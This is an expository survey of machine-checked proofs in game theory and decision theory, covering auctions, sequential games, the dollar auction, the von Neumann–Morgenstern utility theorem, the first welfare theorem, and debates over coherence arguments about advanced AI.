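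One of the untruthful auctions is the *generalized second-price auction*, which search engines have used to sell advertising slots. The highest bidder gets the slot with the most clicks, and the next bidder gets the next slot. For each click, a winner pays the next bid below their own. Suppose a click is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Bob and 4 to Carol, and the two slots bring 10 and 9 clicks. If everyone bids truthfully, Ann gets the top slot at 7 per click and gains 10 × (10 − 7) = 30. If she bids 5 instead, she gets the second slot at 4 per click and gains 9 × (10 − 4) = 54.

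VCG removes this temptation. If Ann takes the top slot, Bob loses one click, worth 7, and Carol loses nine clicks, worth 36. Ann therefore pays 43 and gains 100 − 43 = 57. For the second slot, she would pay 36 and gain 54.

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz had already shown that truthful bidding is not an equilibrium of the generalized second-price auction, so the Rocq counterexample did not overturn anything in the literature. Their paper has now also been formalized in Lean. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias report no fault in any source and write that they do not consider correctness a concern in this literature.

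Jouvelot and Gallego Arias's formalization measures payoffs in natural numbers, for which Rocq's subtraction stops at 0. If Bob pays 10 for something worth 7 to him, his payoff is 0 instead of −3. An auction that charged the winner a million regardless of the bids would then count as truthful for Ann, Bob and Carol, since every bid would give a payoff of 0, although in reality they would all bid low to avoid winning. The theorem that VCG is truthful still holds when losses are counted, because they also prove that VCG never charges truthful bidders more than their value, so truthful payoffs are recorded correctly. Recording losses from other bids as 0 only makes those bids look better, and truthful bidding still does at least as well.

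The 2022 library also assumes that only one outcome has the highest total. VCG is truthful without this assumption, because a truthful bidder has the same payoff in every tied outcome. But ties cause a problem in the library's treatment of search advertising, where it transfers the truthfulness proof from general VCG to a faster version that sorts the bids. If two advertisers bid the same amount, the sorted version may place one of them first while the general definition picks the other. *Abstract VCG* (Jing and Jouvelot, 2026) adds tie-breaking rules for equal bids and proves in Rocq that bidding remains truthful.

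*Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) uses an automatic tool to verify that VCG is truthful, once a person has annotated a few functions. Gallego Arias worked on that project too, but he and Jouvelot later criticized its method for relying on many axioms, because a large set of axioms can easily contain a contradiction.

### Pillage games

Before the auction work, members of the ForMaRE group used Theorema to prove theorems about *pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Windsteiger, 2011, *Using Theorema in the Formalization of Theoretical Economics*). Such a game specifies how powerful each coalition is under any distribution of wealth. A coalition can impose a new distribution if all its members gain and it is more powerful than the people who lose.

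For example, let Ann and Bob share 100 coins, and let a coalition's power equal its wealth. If Ann has 60 coins, she can seize the other 40. If each has 50, neither can take anything. Economists look for a *stable set*, meaning a set of distributions where pillage cannot lead from one member to another but can lead from any distribution outside the set to some member. This differs from a stable matching. Here the stable set consists of the equal split and the two distributions in which one person has everything.

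According to the slides for the 2011 paper, the goal was for a computer to carry out such proofs with as little human help as possible.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who introduced stable sets in their founding work on game theory, conjectured that such sets always exist. As Kerber and colleagues recount, almost a quarter of a century passed before William Lucas published a counterexample in 1968.

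## Sequential games: finite length and numerical payoffs

In a *sequential game*, players take turns and see the earlier moves before they choose. The classic theorem about such games assumes that they end after finitely many moves and that payoffs are numbers. Stéphane Le Roux showed in Rocq that the theorem holds under a much weaker assumption than numerical payoffs. Pierre Lescanne and Matthieu Perrinel used Rocq to study a game without an end, and concluded that economists were wrong to call a certain kind of endless bidding irrational.

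### Solving a game from the end

Suppose Ann moves first. If she goes right, the game ends. If she goes left, Bob chooses how it ends.

```
Ann ── right ──────────────→ Ann 2, Bob 2
  └─── left ── Bob ── left ──→ Ann 1, Bob 0
                 └─── right ─→ Ann 3, Bob 1
```

*Backward induction* solves the game starting from the last move. Bob would go right, because 1 is more than 0. Ann can work this out, so she compares 3 with 2 and goes left.

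A strategy specifies a choice at every point where a player might have to move, even if play never gets there. A list of strategies, one for each player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs. The solution above is one Nash equilibrium. In another, Bob plans to go left, so Ann goes right. Ann gets 2 and would get only 1 by switching. Bob never has to move, so changing his plan gains him nothing.

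This second equilibrium depends on a threat that Bob would not want to carry out. In 1965 Reinhard Selten excluded such cases by defining a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that starts at a player's move. In the part that starts with Bob's move, going left is not an equilibrium.

Harold Kuhn used backward induction in 1953 to prove that every finite sequential game has a Nash equilibrium. With numerical payoffs, the method finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

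### Outcomes without numbers

René Vestergaard formalized part of Kuhn's theorem in Rocq in 2006, for games with two options at each move and natural numbers as payoffs. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, removed both restrictions. His games end in arbitrary outcomes, and each player has a relation that specifies which outcomes they strictly prefer to others. He defines the options at each move as one option plus a possibly empty list of others, which guarantees that the player has at least one choice. An author working on paper would instead draw a few branches and some dots.

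Players without numerical payoffs may be unable to rank some outcomes. Le Roux gives the example of a benevolent player, who prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. If three people can receive (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 1) or (1, 2, 0), this player prefers either of the first two to the last but has no preference between the first two.

Le Roux proved that for any collection of outcomes and any preferences over them, these statements are equivalent:

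- No player's preferences contain a cycle.
- Every finite game with these outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every finite game with these outcomes has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Kuhn's theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that preferences are complete or transitive. It still holds if, for example, Ann prefers juice to coffee and coffee to tea but has no preference between juice and tea. The remaining condition is the weakest under which the theorem covers all finite games. Le Roux also assumes that a procedure can decide whether a player prefers one given outcome to another, because his proof computes the equilibrium.

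If a player's preferences form a cycle, even a game with one player and one move can lack an equilibrium. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea, juice to coffee, and tea to juice, and can choose any of the three. Whatever she picks, she prefers another available drink, so no choice is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to a cycle of any length, so if every game has a Nash equilibrium, no preferences are cyclic. Individuals may rarely have cyclic preferences, but a committee that decides by majority vote can, as the voters who ranked these drinks in the discussion of Arrow's theorem did. Some games have an equilibrium despite the cycle. For example, if only tea and coffee are available, Ann chooses coffee.

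It is harder to prove the other direction, that preferences without cycles guarantee an equilibrium, because ordinary backward induction can fail. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to juice and cannot compare tea with either. She can take juice now, or wait and then choose tea or coffee.

1. Backward induction starts with the later choice. Ann does not prefer coffee to tea, so she may plan to take tea.
2. At the earlier choice, she compares juice with the tea she would get by waiting. She has no preference, so she may take juice.

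But by changing both choices she could have coffee, which she prefers to juice. The result is not even a Nash equilibrium.

Le Roux avoids this by extending each player's preferences to a complete ranking without ties, which is possible exactly when the preferences have no cycles. If Ann's extended ranking puts tea above coffee and coffee above juice, she plans to take tea, so she waits. Backward induction on the extended preferences gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody can reach an outcome they rank higher. Removing the added preferences only removes reasons to deviate, so the strategies remain an equilibrium for the original preferences. Every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, which completes the proof of the equivalence.

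Thomas Krieger noticed in 2003 that backward induction can fail when players weigh several criteria with no common scale. He proved that an equilibrium exists anyway, apparently using probabilities and Nash's theorem, while Le Roux's proof uses neither. The formalization also exposed that many authors treat "backward induction" and "subgame perfect equilibrium" as synonyms, which is correct only if preferences are complete.

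When preferences are incomplete, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium in which no player can get something they prefer. One such equilibrium gives Ann tea and another gives her coffee. The method finds one or the other depending on how it fills in her missing preferences.

### The dollar auction

Kuhn's theorem and Le Roux's both concern finite games. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game that may never end, the *dollar auction*, in which the loser also has to pay. In the version that Lescanne and Perrinel studied, Ann and Bob take turns either to raise their own bid by a fixed amount or to stop. When one of them stops, the other gets the prize, and both pay what they have bid. With a prize of 100 and steps of 5, as in the slides of Lescanne (2014), *Intelligent Escalation and the Principle of Relativity*, the payoffs are:

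| The game ends when | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 95 | 0 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | −5 | 95 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 90 | −5 |
| Ann stops at move 5 | −10 | 90 |

Bidders can't recover money they have already bid, so bidding another 5 for a prize of 100 always looks worthwhile. If both bidders reason this way, they soon pay more than the prize is worth. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars for a one-dollar prize were not uncommon. Economists call this escalation and usually consider it irrational.

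### Reasoning about games that need not end

Backward induction needs a last move to start from. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2010) instead used *coinduction*, a method from computer science for reasoning about objects that may be infinite.

The definition "a game is either a final result, or a player with a choice between two games" can be read inductively or coinductively. The inductive reading covers only games that can be built from final results in finitely many steps. The coinductive reading also covers any game where what remains after each move still fits the definition. The dollar auction qualifies, because each move leaves either a final result or another auction of the same kind.

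To prove by coinduction that a condition holds throughout an infinite game, one assumes that it holds from some later point on and shows that it then holds from the current point too. Using the assumption for the current point would make the argument circular, so Rocq checks that the proof moves at least one step into the game before using it.

The method suits conditions that apply separately at each move, such as "this player has no better choice here". It cannot prove that play ends, because even in endless bidding, play would end from this move if it ended from the next. Lescanne and Perrinel therefore defined ending by ordinary induction, and counted strategies as a subgame perfect equilibrium only if play under them ends from every point in the game.

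They proved in Rocq that the auction has an equilibrium in which Ann always stops and Bob always bids. If Ann instead bids on any of her turns, Bob will outbid her, and she will stop at her next turn having lost another 5. On any of Bob's turns, a bid costs him 5 and wins him 100, because Ann is about to stop. So neither can do better at any point. The same argument works with the roles reversed, so there is also an equilibrium in which Ann always bids and Bob always stops.

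If both players plan to stop at every turn, their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. Ann gets 0 by stopping at once, but if she bid 5, Bob would stop and she would gain 95. Lescanne and Perrinel were at first convinced that these strategies were an equilibrium, and changed their minds only when they failed to prove it in Rocq. This is a clear case of users discovering their own error through a proof assistant, although the counterexample is short and easy to find by hand.

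### Whether the usual verdict comes from cutting the game

Lescanne and Perrinel concluded that continuing to bid can be rational. They accused earlier authors of misapplying a theorem. In their account, those authors made the auction finite by limiting the bidders' budgets, found that the only equilibrium was for both to stop at every turn, and wrongly extended this result to the infinite game. *A simple case of rationality of escalation* (2013) repeats that never starting is the only rational decision in a game cut to finite length.

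Their own payoffs don't support this account. Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 each, enough for two bids. Backward induction gives:

1. At move 4, Bob can make the last bid. He gets 90 if he bids and −5 if he stops, so he bids.
2. At move 3, Ann loses 10 if she bids and 5 if she stops, so she stops.
3. At move 2, Bob gets 95 if he bids and 0 if he stops, so he bids.
4. At move 1, Ann loses 5 if she bids and nothing if she stops, so she stops.

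Ann always stops and Bob always bids, which is one of the two equilibria of the infinite auction. If Bob has only 5, Ann can make the last bid, and the calculation gives the other equilibrium. Neither calculation has both players always stopping, because Ann can gain 95 in the short game too. But cutting the game short hides the fact that the infinite auction has two equilibria, because the calculation for each finite version gives only one of them.

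Removing the cut doesn't produce an equilibrium with escalation either. Abramsky and Winschel (2012), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, proved that the infinite auction has no other subgame perfect equilibria than these two:

- If both players always bid from some point on, play never ends, which the definition excludes.
- If both players stop at some of their turns, then at some point one player stops although the other is the next who would stop. The first player would gain by bidding instead.
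- So one player must always bid. The other cannot win and loses more with every bid, and must therefore stop at every turn.

In both equilibria, the auction ends after at most one bid. Martin Osborne calls escalation "inconsistent with a subgame perfect equilibrium" in a textbook that Lescanne quotes as a source of the mistaken verdict. Osborne limits the bidders' wealth, but his statement is also true without a limit if players do not randomize. Shubik analysed the game without a fixed end because, he wrote, "no particularly interesting general phenomena appear if an upper bound is introduced".

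Extrapolating from finite games can also give the right answer. In the centipede game, both players would get more by continuing for a long time, but a player who continues loses a little if the other stops at the next turn. In any finite version, players who reason by backward induction stop at once. Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, proved in Rocq that always stopping is also a subgame perfect equilibrium of an infinite version.

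### What they assume about beliefs, payoffs and budgets

The theorems about equilibria are correct, so the disagreement is about whether they imply that escalation is rational. Lescanne formalized this step too. In his definition, a game has a rational escalation if it contains an endless sequence of moves, each prescribed by some subgame perfect equilibrium. The dollar auction meets this definition. Ann bids because in one equilibrium Bob is about to stop, and Bob bids because in the other Ann is about to stop.

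This definition lets the players follow different equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other right, each is following some equilibrium, but they crash. A game theorist would say that these drivers are not in equilibrium and that at least one of them was wrong about the other. Rocq could not check whether the definition of escalation captures what people mean by rational behaviour. Lescanne and Perrinel accuse other authors of misapplying a theorem, but they themselves apply a sound theorem without a condition that their conclusion needs, that both players expect the same equilibrium.

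Endless bidding in the auction also requires the players to keep making the same mistake. Abramsky and Winschel point out that after both have bid once, both know they are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium, and "all bets are off". They suggest modelling the players' beliefs explicitly. Lescanne conceded in 2011 that an escalating player should at some point revise the belief that resources are infinite. His 2014 slides call escalating players "intelligent" and reserve "rational" for people who also revise their beliefs. But *The risk of divergence* (2015) again classes endless bidding as rational.

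Their assumption about payoffs is less important. They assign no payoff to endless bidding, arguing that nobody could compute one. They also let a player who considers deviating change only finitely many choices, because they think a person cannot plan infinitely many changes. Standard theory would allow Ann to switch from always stopping to always bidding, but if Bob always bids, she would lose an unlimited amount. She would therefore not want to switch, and both equilibria remain.

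This restriction could matter in other games. Suppose a lone player gets 0 for stopping at any turn and 1 for never stopping. If the player plans to stop at every turn, they can gain only by changing all of these infinitely many choices. Game theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming that payoffs in the distant future hardly matter, for instance because players discount them. Abramsky and Winschel's results don't need this assumption, but they also give endless play no payoff.

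Lescanne and Perrinel explicitly assume that budgets are unlimited. They suggest that people in experiments bid so high because nobody has told them the game is finite. This may be true of some bidders, but the cited experiments do not show what bidders believed about the game's length.

Randomized strategies can also explain long bidding without mistaken beliefs. Suppose both bidders stop with probability 5% at every turn. A further bid costs Ann 5 and gives her a 5% chance of winning 100 before her next turn, so on average she neither gains nor loses by bidding. The same is true of Bob. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinite auction. Bidding ends with probability 1, but in about a third of auctions the two bidders together pay more than the prize is worth. Rational players can therefore escalate to some extent. The Rocq model leaves out this explanation because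 its strategies never involve chance. Even this equilibrium does not fully account for Shubik's report, since total payments would reach three times the value of the prize in only about one auction in twenty.

### Conditions in the Lean libraries

The most general Lean library for this subject, *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, covers simultaneous, sequential and repeated games, auctions and bargaining. Its documentation lists which theorems still depend on something being finite. Textbooks often state such conditions only once, in the definition of a game.

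Its version of backward induction requires a finite game tree and finitely many actions at each move. A player with infinitely many actions may have no best one, in which case even a one-move game has no equilibrium. Osborne's textbook, as quoted by Lescanne, notes that a game of limited length may still offer infinitely many actions.

The library's version of Nash's theorem, that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, requires each player's set of strategies to be finite and nonempty. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium even with randomization, because some player can always do better by naming larger numbers. The library allows infinitely many outcomes as long as payoffs are bounded, which ensures that expected payoffs exist.

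A player using a *mixed* strategy draws a complete plan at random before the game starts, while a player using a *behavioral* strategy randomizes separately at each move. Another theorem by Kuhn states that each kind of strategy can produce the same results as the other if players have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did earlier.

Suppose Ann chooses left or right twice and has forgotten her first choice when she makes the second. With a mixed strategy, she can toss a fair coin beforehand to decide whether to go left twice or right twice. No behavioral strategy can do this, because randomizing separately at each choice would sometimes give one left and one right.

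The library proves the two directions separately. In its model, replacing a behavioral strategy with a mixed one needs no condition on memory, though this direction can fail in models where a player can pass the same decision point twice without noticing. Replacing a mixed strategy with a behavioral one does need a condition, but a weaker one is enough than the perfect recall assumed in the usual statement of the theorem.

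Readers still have to check which theorem a file contains. For example, the "one direction" of Arrow's theorem in the library's social choice section is the easy converse of the famous result. It shows that a dictatorship satisfies unanimity and independence.

Other Lean projects are narrower. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves Nash's theorem from a result about finite combinatorial structures and leaves sequential and repeated games for later. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes games between programs that can read each other's code. It identifies ten definitions that a reader has to trust and states every case in its tables as either a theorem or an open problem.

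## Expected utility: completeness, continuity and the set of lotteries

Le Roux's players did not need numerical payoffs because every outcome of his games was certain. When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough. Someone who prefers juice to coffee and coffee to tea still has to decide whether coffee is better than an even chance of juice or tea. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which such a person acts as if maximizing the average value of a utility function. The theorem is correct, and Isabelle has checked it. A Lean version from 2025 has a faulty axiom, and some arguments about AI use the theorem without one of its conditions.

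### The theorem and its proof

A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sure outcome is also a lottery. If p and r are lotteries, αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that runs p with probability α and r otherwise. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and four axioms about a person's preferences over lotteries. Two of them are familiar: completeness, which rules out incomparable lotteries, and transitivity. The other two are:

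- *Independence*: if 0 < α ≤ 1, then p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same r into both lotteries changes nothing.
- *Continuity*: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then q ties with αp + (1 − α)r for some α from 0 to 1.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u on the outcomes represents them, meaning that p ≿ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q). Here EU(p), the *expected utility* of p, is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes x.

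Suppose Ann ranks juice above coffee above tea, and she is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 70% chance of juice and a 30% chance of tea. Her utilities can then be 1 for juice, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for tea. An even chance of juice or tea has expected utility 0.5. A lottery with a 60% chance of coffee, 10% of juice and 30% of tea has expected utility 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.52, so she prefers it to the even chance.

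The general proof follows the same route:

1. Pick a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. They exist because there are finitely many outcomes and preferences are complete and transitive. If b and w tie, independence makes all lotteries tie, and any constant u works.
2. Otherwise, a higher chance of b instead of w is always better, by independence.
3. For each outcome x, let u(x) be the probability of b at which a lottery between b and w ties with x. Continuity guarantees that this number exists, and step 2 that there is only one.
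4. In any lottery p, replace each outcome with the tied lottery from step 3. Independence allows each replacement, and transitivity allows one after another. The result gives b with probability EU(p) and w otherwise. Ann's second lottery becomes a 52% chance of juice and a 48% chance of tea.
5. By step 2, the lottery with the higher expected utility is better.

Step 3 also depends on completeness, because the continuity axiom applies to x only if Ann can compare x with b and w.

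### What the Isabelle proof found

Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk published an Isabelle proof in July 2018. The current release, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, adds assumptions only as the proof needs them. It first assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, which are enough to prove step 2 for any set of outcomes. It then assumes finitely many outcomes in order to find a best and a worst one, and it adds continuity last.

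Parsert and Kaliszyk report no mistakes in the published proofs, but they identify one lemma that they say the literature never mentions. Their independence axiom always puts the shared lottery r on the right of the mixture. It follows easily that if an agent is indifferent between p and q, the agent is also indifferent between αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. The same claim with r on the left needs its own proof, which swaps the order and the probabilities. On paper both orders describe the same lottery, so this is hardly a gap in the published proofs.

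Their file also separates two functions that textbooks often call "the utility function". One assigns numbers to outcomes, and the other assigns each lottery its expected utility.

Another theorem in the file is meant to state that utility is linear, but its statement is too weak, and Isabelle's proof check did not reveal this. As written, the theorem states that for any p, q and α there is some function u with u(αp + (1 − α)q) = αu(p) + (1 − α)u(q). Any constant function satisfies this equation, and the statement doesn't mention preferences. An earlier lemma states the intended result for the right function, so the main theorem is unaffected. The file also contains an outdated comment that one definition of utility has "no proven relation yet" to the main development, though the file's last theorem proves that relation.

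### Infinitely many outcomes

The theorem also holds for infinitely many outcomes if each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many of them. There may then be no best or worst outcome, but the proof can measure utility against any two outcomes where one is preferred to the other.

If a lottery can spread its probability over infinitely many outcomes, the four axioms no longer guarantee an expected-utility representation. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob values each lottery by the probability that it makes a draw from a continuous range. A sure number is worth 0 to him, a uniform draw from the whole range is worth 1, and a coin toss between the two is worth 1/2. Mixing lotteries averages these values, so Bob satisfies all four axioms. But he is indifferent among all sure numbers, so u would have to be constant. Every lottery would then have the same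 expected utility, although Bob prefers the uniform draw to any sure number.

Expected utility can also be infinite if u has no upper limit, and Isabelle's library gives an infinite expected utility the value 0. The file's definition of a utility function allows infinitely many outcomes, so anyone reusing it in that case could get a misleading result. The main theorem avoids this by assuming finitely many outcomes.

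### A continuity axiom that only indifference satisfies

Jingyuan Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean version that also assumes finitely many outcomes. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and one for ties, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual axiom. The proof needs completeness to infer that q is strictly better than p when p ≿ q fails. The strict axiom then implies the same preference between the corresponding mixtures.

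Continuity caused the trouble. Textbooks use at least two versions, which are equivalent given the other three axioms, and Li's is a third:

| Version | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle file | p ≿ q ≿ r | some mixture of p and r ties with q |
| Common alternative | p is strictly better than q, and q than r | one mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse |
| Li | p ≿ q ≿ r, and p is strictly better than r | as in the row above |

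Li's condition allows q to be the same lottery as p. Let both be a sure cup of juice, and let r be a sure cup of tea. The axiom then requires some mixture of juice and tea to be strictly better than juice. But Li also proves from independence that every such mixture is strictly worse than juice.

Therefore, nobody with even one strict preference can satisfy the printed axioms. Only someone indifferent among all lotteries can, and for that person the theorem is trivially true with u = 0. A valid Lean proof would not reveal the problem, because the deduction is correct. Requiring p to be strictly better than q and q strictly better than r, as Li's own worked example does, fixes this. Cases where q ties with p or r then need no axiom, since q already ties with the mixture that has α = 1 or α = 0.

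Li writes that the Lean version avoids "boundary cases where the mixture becomes trivial", but those are the cases where it fails. Testing the axioms on Ann's preferences would have exposed the failure. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this check proves only that they satisfy independence.

The paper then defines what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences, and here too the formal conditions differ from their descriptions:

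- *Deference* should make the AI respect clear human preferences. As printed, if humans prefer q to everything that they prefer p to, the AI must rank p at least as high as q. This is backwards.
- *Safety* should make the AI avoid catastrophes. As printed, for every lottery that risks a catastrophe, some lottery must be at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this rules out nothing.

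Because the definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, the only AI system that meets the definition is indifferent among all lotteries, including those that make a catastrophe certain.

A later listing declares as an axiom that a learned reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a nonempty set of comparisons that don't directly contradict each other. The code doesn't require a model's preferences to be related to its utility function, so one can define a model that ranks one lottery above another and compares nothing else. This model fits a data set containing only that comparison, but its preferences are incomplete. The axiom is therefore false, and Lean can prove anything from a false axiom. By contrast, Garg reports that the more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas in EconCSLib use no axioms beyond Lean's own.

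### How much freedom a utility function has

Li's other main theorem, on uniqueness, is that if two expected utility functions u and v represent the same preferences over lotteries, then v = αu + β for some numbers α > 0 and β. The theorem holds for any preferences that have such functions, so it does not depend on the faulty axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove only an easy part of the converse, that multiplying u by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged.

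Without lotteries, many more changes to the utilities preserve the preferences. Squaring Ann's utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which rank the three drinks as before. But coffee, which was better than a 60% chance of juice and a 40% chance of tea, would now be worse. The theorem therefore shows that relative differences in utility matter for lotteries, which contradicts the claim in Li's commentary that uniqueness fits the view of utility as "an ordinal concept", meaning one that only ranks.

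The commentary also contains an arithmetic slip. Li gives Paris, Rome and a remote village the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, multiplies them by 4 and adds 1, and prints 5, 3.5 and 1. Rome's utility should be 3.8. A value of 3.5 would make Rome as good as a 62.5% chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, instead of a 70% chance.

Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalized parts of a related theory in which options have several attributes and total utility is a sum with one term for each attribute. Where they had not proved a major step, they wrote it into the theorem as a named assumption instead of declaring it as an axiom. While working on uniqueness, they drafted a condition that required one fixed difference in utility to equal every number one might prescribe. Lean exposed the mistake in a simple model, and they corrected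 it.

The paper's main claim is that the *Thomsen condition* does not follow from the other axioms it lists. For options with two attributes, the condition requires that if (a, f) ties with (c, e), and (c, d) ties with (b, f), then (a, d) ties with (b, e). The paper's counterexample is a preference with additive utilities, but all such preferences satisfy the Thomsen condition in its usual form. For instance, if Ann ranks pairs of numbers by their sum, the two ties mean that a + f = c + e and c + d = b + f. Adding these equations and cancelling c and f gives a + d = b + e. The Lean theorem named in the paper states only the narrower result that the axioms do not guarantee a sufficiently fine grid for measuring utility.

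### The first welfare theorem

Parsert and Kaliszyk's work on expected utility builds on their earlier project about markets. In *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem* (Kaliszyk and Parsert, 2018), they proved in Isabelle that the division of goods in a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other feasible division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone takes prices as given and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, and total purchases do not exceed what is available.

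The theorem assumes that people are never fully satisfied. Suppose Ann has three cups of juice but enjoys only one, while Bob has one cup and wants more. At any positive price, keeping what they have is an equilibrium, because Ann has nothing better to buy and Bob cannot afford more. But giving Bob two of Ann's cups would make him better off without making her worse off.

*Local non-satiation* excludes such cases. It says that for every bundle, however small a change one allows, some bundle within that distance is strictly better. The proof for an economy without firms goes as follows:

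1. Suppose another feasible division is at least as good for everyone and better for Bob. Bob's new bundle must cost more than his budget, or he would have bought it.
2. Everyone else's new bundle costs at least their whole budget. If Ann's cost less, she could afford a slightly different bundle that was strictly better, so her original choice would not have been the best available.
3. All the new bundles together therefore cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth. This is impossible, because a feasible division uses no more than those goods and no price is negative.

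Textbooks define local non-satiation differently. Kaliszyk and Parsert proved that two versions, one stated with distances and one with small balls around a bundle, are equivalent. Another textbook assumes *monotone* preferences instead, meaning that a larger bundle is always strictly better. This implies local non-satiation only under the condition that anyone who can consume a bundle can also consume every larger one. For example, if nobody can consume more than 50 apples, a person with monotone preferences who has 50 apples and likes nothing else has no better bundle nearby. An author who assumed monotone preferences in a proof that relies on local non-satiation would therefore need that condition too.

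The project also found unnecessary assumptions. In a model with firms, textbooks often require that the sets of possible consumption and production plans be convex, so that any average of two possible plans is also possible. The welfare theorem does not need this assumption. Kaliszyk and Parsert think some writers include it because they also want to prove that an equilibrium exists.

The prose account of Walras' law, a lemma used to prove the theorem, is less precise than the formal version. In the prose, supply equals demand once everyone has chosen their best bundle, while in the formal statement the goods people want cost as much in total as the goods available. If tea and coffee have the same price, the formal law would still hold if people wanted ten more cups of tea than were available and ten fewer cups of coffee.

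### Money pumps

In discussions of AI alignment, people cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and others such as Cox's theorem about probability, to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, describes and disputes this argument. Proponents say theorems show that unless an agent acts like an expected utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed. They conclude that a capable AI system would avoid such strategies and so end up maximizing expected utility. Thornley considers such arguments moderately important to the case that AI threatens human existence.

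The usual evidence is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea, juice to coffee, and tea to juice, which violates transitivity. Starting with tea, she pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap that for juice, and a third to get tea back. She has lost three pennies, and the cycle can repeat.

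A similar trick can take money from some people whose preferences violate independence. Suppose Ann prefers p to q, but prefers an even chance of q or r to an even chance of p or r. She starts with a ticket that pays p if a coin lands heads and r if it lands tails. Before the toss, she pays to replace p with q. If the coin lands heads, she pays again to change q back to p, which she could have had without paying anything. She can avoid this loss by making a plan before the toss and keeping to it.

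Nothing like this happens to someone who violates only continuity. Suppose Bob always chooses the lottery with the lowest risk of poison, and considers taste only when the risks are equal. No mixture of juice and poison ties with coffee for him, so no utility function represents his preferences. But his ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so he can pick the best plan available. The *Math appendix* for the LessWrong post “Why you must maximize expected utility” proves results of this kind without continuity, but still assumes that preferences are complete.

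### Thornley's objection to completeness

Thornley replies that the cited theorems assume completeness and do not show that incomplete preferences lead to losses. Let A be a week in Rome, A+ the same week with free breakfast, and B a week in the mountains. Ann prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. She can't compare Rome with the mountains, and a free breakfast doesn't change that. A and B are not tied, because then she would prefer A+ to B.

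A trader might try to exploit her:

1. Ann has A+, and the trader offers B in exchange. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. The trader offers A for B. Again she may accept.

She now has A, which is worse than the A+ she started with. She can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. By her own standards she loses nothing by refusing, since she does not prefer A to B. With cyclic preferences, she could stop the trades only by refusing a drink she preferred.

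Ann's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them and she does not maximize expected utility. Le Roux's theorem about preferences without cycles, checked in Rocq, still supports Thornley. It guarantees that a single player in a finite game without chance has a strategy for which she prefers no other available outcome to the one she gets. Ann can therefore avoid dominated strategies in any such game.

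### What defenders can say

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title wrong and said that critics must argue against completeness itself. Another objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. This commenter preferred the looser usage of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which covers any theorem showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour have some kind of coherence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem may qualify under this definition, but changing the definition does not show that incomparable options do any harm.

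A better answer uses chance. Suppose a coin decides what Ann can choose from. If it lands heads, she chooses between A+ and B, and if it lands tails, between A and B. She has four possible plans:

| On heads | On tails | She gets | An expected utility maximizer could choose this if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | A+ or A | B is no better than A |
| A+ | B | A+ or B | B is at least as good as A and no better than A+ |
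| B | B | B | B is at least as good as A+ |
| B | A | B or A | never |

The last plan gives an even chance of A or B. The second plan gives an even chance of A+ or B, which is strictly better by independence. But neither choice in the last plan goes against Ann's preferences, and the policy about options she has turned down doesn't help, because if the coin lands tails she has never had the chance to turn down A+. She can avoid the dominated plan only by comparing whole plans before the toss.

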